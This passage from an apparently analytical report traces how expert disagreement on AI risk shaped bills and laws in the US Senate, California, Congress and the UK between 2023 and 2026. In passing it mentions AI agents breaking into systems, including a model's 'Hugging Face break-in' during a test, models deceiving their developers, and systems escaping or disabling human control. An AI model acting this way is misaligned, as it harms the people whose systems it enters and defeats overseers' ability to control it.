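A trace, such as a proposal in testimony that reappears in a bill, is more reliable evidence. It is stronger if the proposal is distinctive, if the forum came first, and if the drafters say where they got it. Russell asked the Senate for a compulsory "kill switch" in July 2023, and bills with that name or something like it have since appeared in Sacramento, Washington and London. That trace is weak because an off switch is an obvious idea. Even a strong trace does not prove that the forum was necessary,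 since a witness could have sent the same proposal to a senator's staff.

### From licences to tests in the US Senate

The effect of Altman's May 2023 suggestion of licences is fairly easy to trace. That September Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard him, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The rule for general-purpose models resembles Altman's plan, and the rule for high-risk uses is closer to what Montgomery of IBM had wanted. Licences would depend on testing models before release and reporting incidents, and people harmed by AI could sue.

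Altman had also dined with about 60 House members the evening before he testified. The hearing may have been only the public part of a lobbying campaign that would have reached the senators anyway.

Congress did not enact the framework. In May 2024 the four senators who had run the AI Insight Forums published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for the Senate's committees. The roadmap supported at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research but did not propose a licensing body. It asked committees to agree with experts on a definition of AGI, estimate how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy from that analysis.

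This made part of the policy depend on an estimate that experts could not agree on. The guests at Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios had already given him figures ranging from zero to double digits. The roadmap also asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model is released, which they could do without agreeing on a P(doom).

Altman changed his position too, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then the White House opposed heavy regulation and OpenAI had much more to lose from a delay, so it would be a mistake to attribute the decline of licensing to the scientific dispute.

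In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. A company that refused to take part could not deploy its system, which keeps a small part of the senators' earlier licensing proposal.

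The two senators were still asking for a vote a year later. In a letter to congressional leaders, they argued that the recent break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They relied on these incidents even though Blumenthal had been holding hearings on the subject for more than three years.

### California moves from liability to disclosure

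California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to work out in advance how a model might cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would also have had to keep the ability to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to meet these requirements, though amendments in August 2024 limited most penalties to cases in which harm had occurred or was imminent.

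How much care the duty required depended on predictions about AI. If LeCun is right that a takeover by AI is very unlikely, very little care is enough to prevent one, but if Hinton is right, perhaps no current precaution is enough. A court would have had to decide what was reasonable while the experts still disagreed.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig told the politicians in a letter that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Academics at the University of California and elsewhere warned in a rival letter that it would discourage companies from publishing the open models that university researchers rely on. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist who had recently founded an AI company, made a similar argument in *Fortune* magazine.

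The two letters addressed partly different questions. A person could agree with Hinton about extinction and still worry about the bill's effect on university research, or agree with LeCun about extinction and still think large companies should test their products. But legislators saw famous scientists for and against the same bill, and passed it anyway at the end of August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His stated reason was a lack of evidence, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also had political reasons, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill and eight of California's Democrats in Congress had asked him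 to veto it.

Newsom asked Li and two other scholars, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert working group. Its final document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that independent experts assess the risks. It also called for whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Its historical examples included tobacco and fossil fuel companies that knew more about the harm from their products than the public did.

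The working group did not treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage. It also said that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people most worried about AI were right, but did not say whether they were. Li had opposed SB 1047, so her support for mandatory disclosure is better evidence of common ground than another letter from Hinton or Bengio would have been.

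Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he amended it to add disclosure rules and said they drew on the working group's report. Newsom signed the bill that September, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Before release | Assess the danger and put safeguards in place | Publish a report on the model |
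| After an incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Shutdown | Keep the ability to shut the model down | No such requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |

This is the strongest evidence of influence in any of the four histories. The report came first, the bill adopted its main ideas, and Wiener said so. But the report was influential partly because Newsom had asked for it. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and a bill that followed the advice of Newsom's own experts was more likely to get it. An equally good report from a university might have had much less influence.

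The earlier worked example shows when it is worth waiting for evidence. Suppose a legislator thinks the worried expert, who says 20%, and the sceptic, who says 0.1%, are equally likely to be right. If she adopts the expensive measure now, it is worth 1.005 on average and costs 0.5, for a net gain of about 0.5. If she could first learn from disclosure which expert was right, she would adopt the measure only if the worried expert was. She would then gain 1.5 half the time and nothing the other half, or 0.75 on average.

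The evidence would therefore be worth about 0.25, half the price of the measure. But if waiting for it would lose her more than about a quarter of the measure's benefit, she should act at once. Real disclosures will also reveal much less than this evidence would, as the forecasts in the adversarial collaboration suggest.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. One advantage of the law is that outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a plan it is legally bound to follow, as the Midas Project did.

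The law may not require companies to report some of the most useful evidence. Its definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their developers outside a test. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and apparently injured nobody, so California might have learned about it only because the companies chose to disclose it.

LaCasse reports that Newsom has since signed two more bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. These laws revive some of the outside checking in SB 1047, but not its shutdown requirement. The deadlines, 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029, are late given that Clark expected AI to become very powerful by early 2027.

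Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft federal law that borrows language from California's recent laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). San Francisco voters then elected Wiener to Congress in November, so he can argue for California's approach there himself.

### Washington and New York in autumn 2026

Congress had many bills before it by the autumn. These five cover most of the main ideas, and none had become law by early December.

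| Bill | Main sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Government tests of advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Power to order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Greg Casar | A permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI |
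| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Chris Murphy | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents |

Hawley announced his liability bill the day before the "Rogue AI" hearing, according to Roll Call, so the timing is not evidence that the testimony produced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction the day after the hearing, as if the testimony had led to it. The bill applies a recklessness test to developers and would also cover users who deploy agents recklessly. If a later version makes developers strictly liable, as Ohm recommended at the hearing, that would be a sign that his testimony influenced the bill.

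The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Chris Painter of METR asked for more public information about incidents and how well safeguards work. This information would help Hawley's plan, because victims can hardly sue over a failure that a company kept secret.

The AI Kill Switch Act was prompted more by an incident than by a forum. Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to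 customers and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the break-in, which began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what witnesses agreed on about testing. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November. Its two authors disagree over whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

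Sanders chose the most drastic option, a bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced development until the department had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

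Crowell & Moring's summary lists other criteria, including the abilities to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Models have already done both. If either ability were enough on its own, the ban would cover existing products as well as the machines Hinton fears, so its scope depends heavily on how the criteria combine.

LaCasse reported Sanders's plans for a ban before the closed briefing with Hinton took place, so the briefing was not the source of the bill, though it may have helped Sanders find support or refine the details. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that when Sanders announced the bill, he said scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat. That overstates their agreement. By 2 December he had a better argument, telling the Senate that his critics might be right and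 that he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Common Dreams, 2026). This argument for precaution does not require the experts to agree. The bill was still in committee in early November, and he plans to reintroduce it in January.

New York's city council was already considering three bills when it heard from Coxon and the companies on 5 October. According to The Indian Express, one would make companies disclose information about their AI tools, another would require outside approval of AI systems in the city, and a third would give whistleblowers a share of the fines. The hearing produced memorable answers about risk, but its main effect was probably to draw attention to the issue, since the bills predated it and a city can do little about a model that a company trains and tests elsewhere.

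The White House resisted binding rules. Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls and audits, which he described as "morally binding". Blumenthal replied at Hawley's hearing that companies could simply stop being morally bound. Nobody can enforce the accord, but it shows that even a president who dismisses the danger may want to be seen acting on it.

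House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed emergency legislation, saying it would make the US lose the race with China. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the election. A senator who introduces a bill at that point is mostly making a promise to voters. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Sanders saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

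The Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though some of them could have been concerned about electricity prices rather than extinction. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him.

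Lawmakers also have to agree among themselves. WPXI reports that leading proposals include safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but that lawmakers had not decided what to do about state laws or whether to create a new Senate committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress when AI systems go wrong.

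Before the new Congress meets on 3 January, Republicans hoped to pass the bill Obernolte had co-written in the summer, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American testing body's current budget at about $10 million, an eighth of its British counterpart's. The bill's tenfold increase would matter to anyone who thinks better evidence could narrow the dispute.

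### Alex Sobel's bill and the British government

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that no bill had appeared more than a year after the election, and blamed "competing priorities".

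Sobel introduced his own bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), so its text came from lobbying rather than a parliamentary inquiry. Coxon announced his departure on the same day, too late to have prompted the bill, but his warning may have helped it attract support. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back the bill.

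The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can circumvent or disable the human authorities responsible. This definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but it requires somebody to predict what a system could do before anyone builds it. Sceptics who think such a system is impossible might not mind the ban, since they would expect it never to apply. They would have more reason to object to the bill's other powers, which let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to a superintelligence.

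The UK government declined to support the ban. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was considering narrower national security measures instead. The government also rejected proposals in the House of Lords for an emergency power to shut down AI systems or data centres, saying that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" when people could still develop or misuse systems elsewhere. That is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but a weaker one for refusing a power to protect a British hospital from an AI system running in a British data centre.

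Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, its first full debate, on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described Lake's forthcoming debate as the first on the subject in the Commons. This suggests that Sobel's bill had received little or no debate.

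Burnham nevertheless changed his tone. At the end of November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries in 2027.

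The Commons business committee had published its report on gaps in British safeguards 12 days earlier, and Sobel had been campaigning for months. Either may have influenced Burnham, but the reasons he gave were the AI Security Institute's letter and recent conversations with Amodei and Hassabis. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also reports that he had evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the government's welfare department the week before. He used his public appearance to announce a change that had probably begun elsewhere.

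### Does expert disagreement cause delay?

There is some evidence that expert disagreement delays and weakens regulation. The Senate's AI roadmap asked for an estimate of the risk before a policy on AGI, and Governor Newsom wanted more analysis before he would sign a law. After he vetoed SB 1047, California took another year to enact SB 53, which was weaker than the bill he had vetoed.

Congress is slow even when experts agree. It has debated a general privacy law for many years without passing one, although regulating the sale of personal data doesn't require settling any dispute about superintelligence. Solender observes that Congress now tends to pass major bipartisan laws after crises, citing the infrastructure and semiconductor laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The Straits Times describes responsibility for AI as scattered across committees that rarely act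 together, because AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection.

Several of the delays would remain even if Hinton and LeCun agreed about the risk. Trahan and Obernolte would still disagree about state laws, and committee leaders would still defend their jurisdiction. A government that thought the risk was 20% might still refuse to slow down unless China did. In Britain, Sobel attributed Labour's broken promise to competing priorities, although he had no reason to draw attention to doubts about the science. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found in October that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address and how far they should go, which is partly a scientific problem and partly a political one.

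Politicians have also acted without waiting for agreement. The California legislature passed SB 1047 weeks after receiving letters for and against it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This was five months after the extinction statement, and LeCun still publicly disagreed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Burnham called for urgent action in the same speech where he quoted officials who were "highly uncertain" about their own conclusion.

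Expert disagreement seems to matter most when someone with the power to block a law already has another reason to block it. Politicians who fear losing investment or losing a race can point to the disagreement and ask for more research, while those who want to act can point to it and say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

### Does disagreement lead to measures both camps can accept?

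Legislators can vote for disclosure or tests without saying which experts are right about extinction. California is the best example. Scientists disagreed about a duty to prevent disasters, and the state passed a law that makes companies describe their precautions. The move in the Senate from licences to government tests looks similar.

It is less clear that expert disagreement led lawmakers to choose disclosure over liability. Companies also preferred disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Sceptics, the largest companies and scientists worried about existential risk can all tolerate the law, but it may owe more to the companies than to the scientists.

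Anthropic's draft federal bill shows how this can affect the details. It includes outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, which both camps might welcome. But only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Bourgon, who expects very little warning, would say that a judge could not act in time.

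Agreement on a measure does not guarantee that it will pass, either. Audits and incident reports have support from both parties, yet the FRONTIER Act has stalled in a dispute over state laws. A law on billion-dollar disasters that suits both camps may also do nothing to address the concerns of researchers who worry most about discrimination. Civil society groups made a similar complaint about the Senate's roadmap in 2024 and published a rival report calling for rules on harms AI was already causing.

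The bans are the clearest counterexamples. Sanders and Sobel responded to disagreement among experts by adopting the policy preferred by the most worried scientists, while Trump responded by calling the fear a hoax. Support for a ban also grew in 2026 while experts remained divided. Representative Ro Khanna was one of the eight Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later he co-sponsored Sanders's ban, and he now plans a bill to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards are in place.
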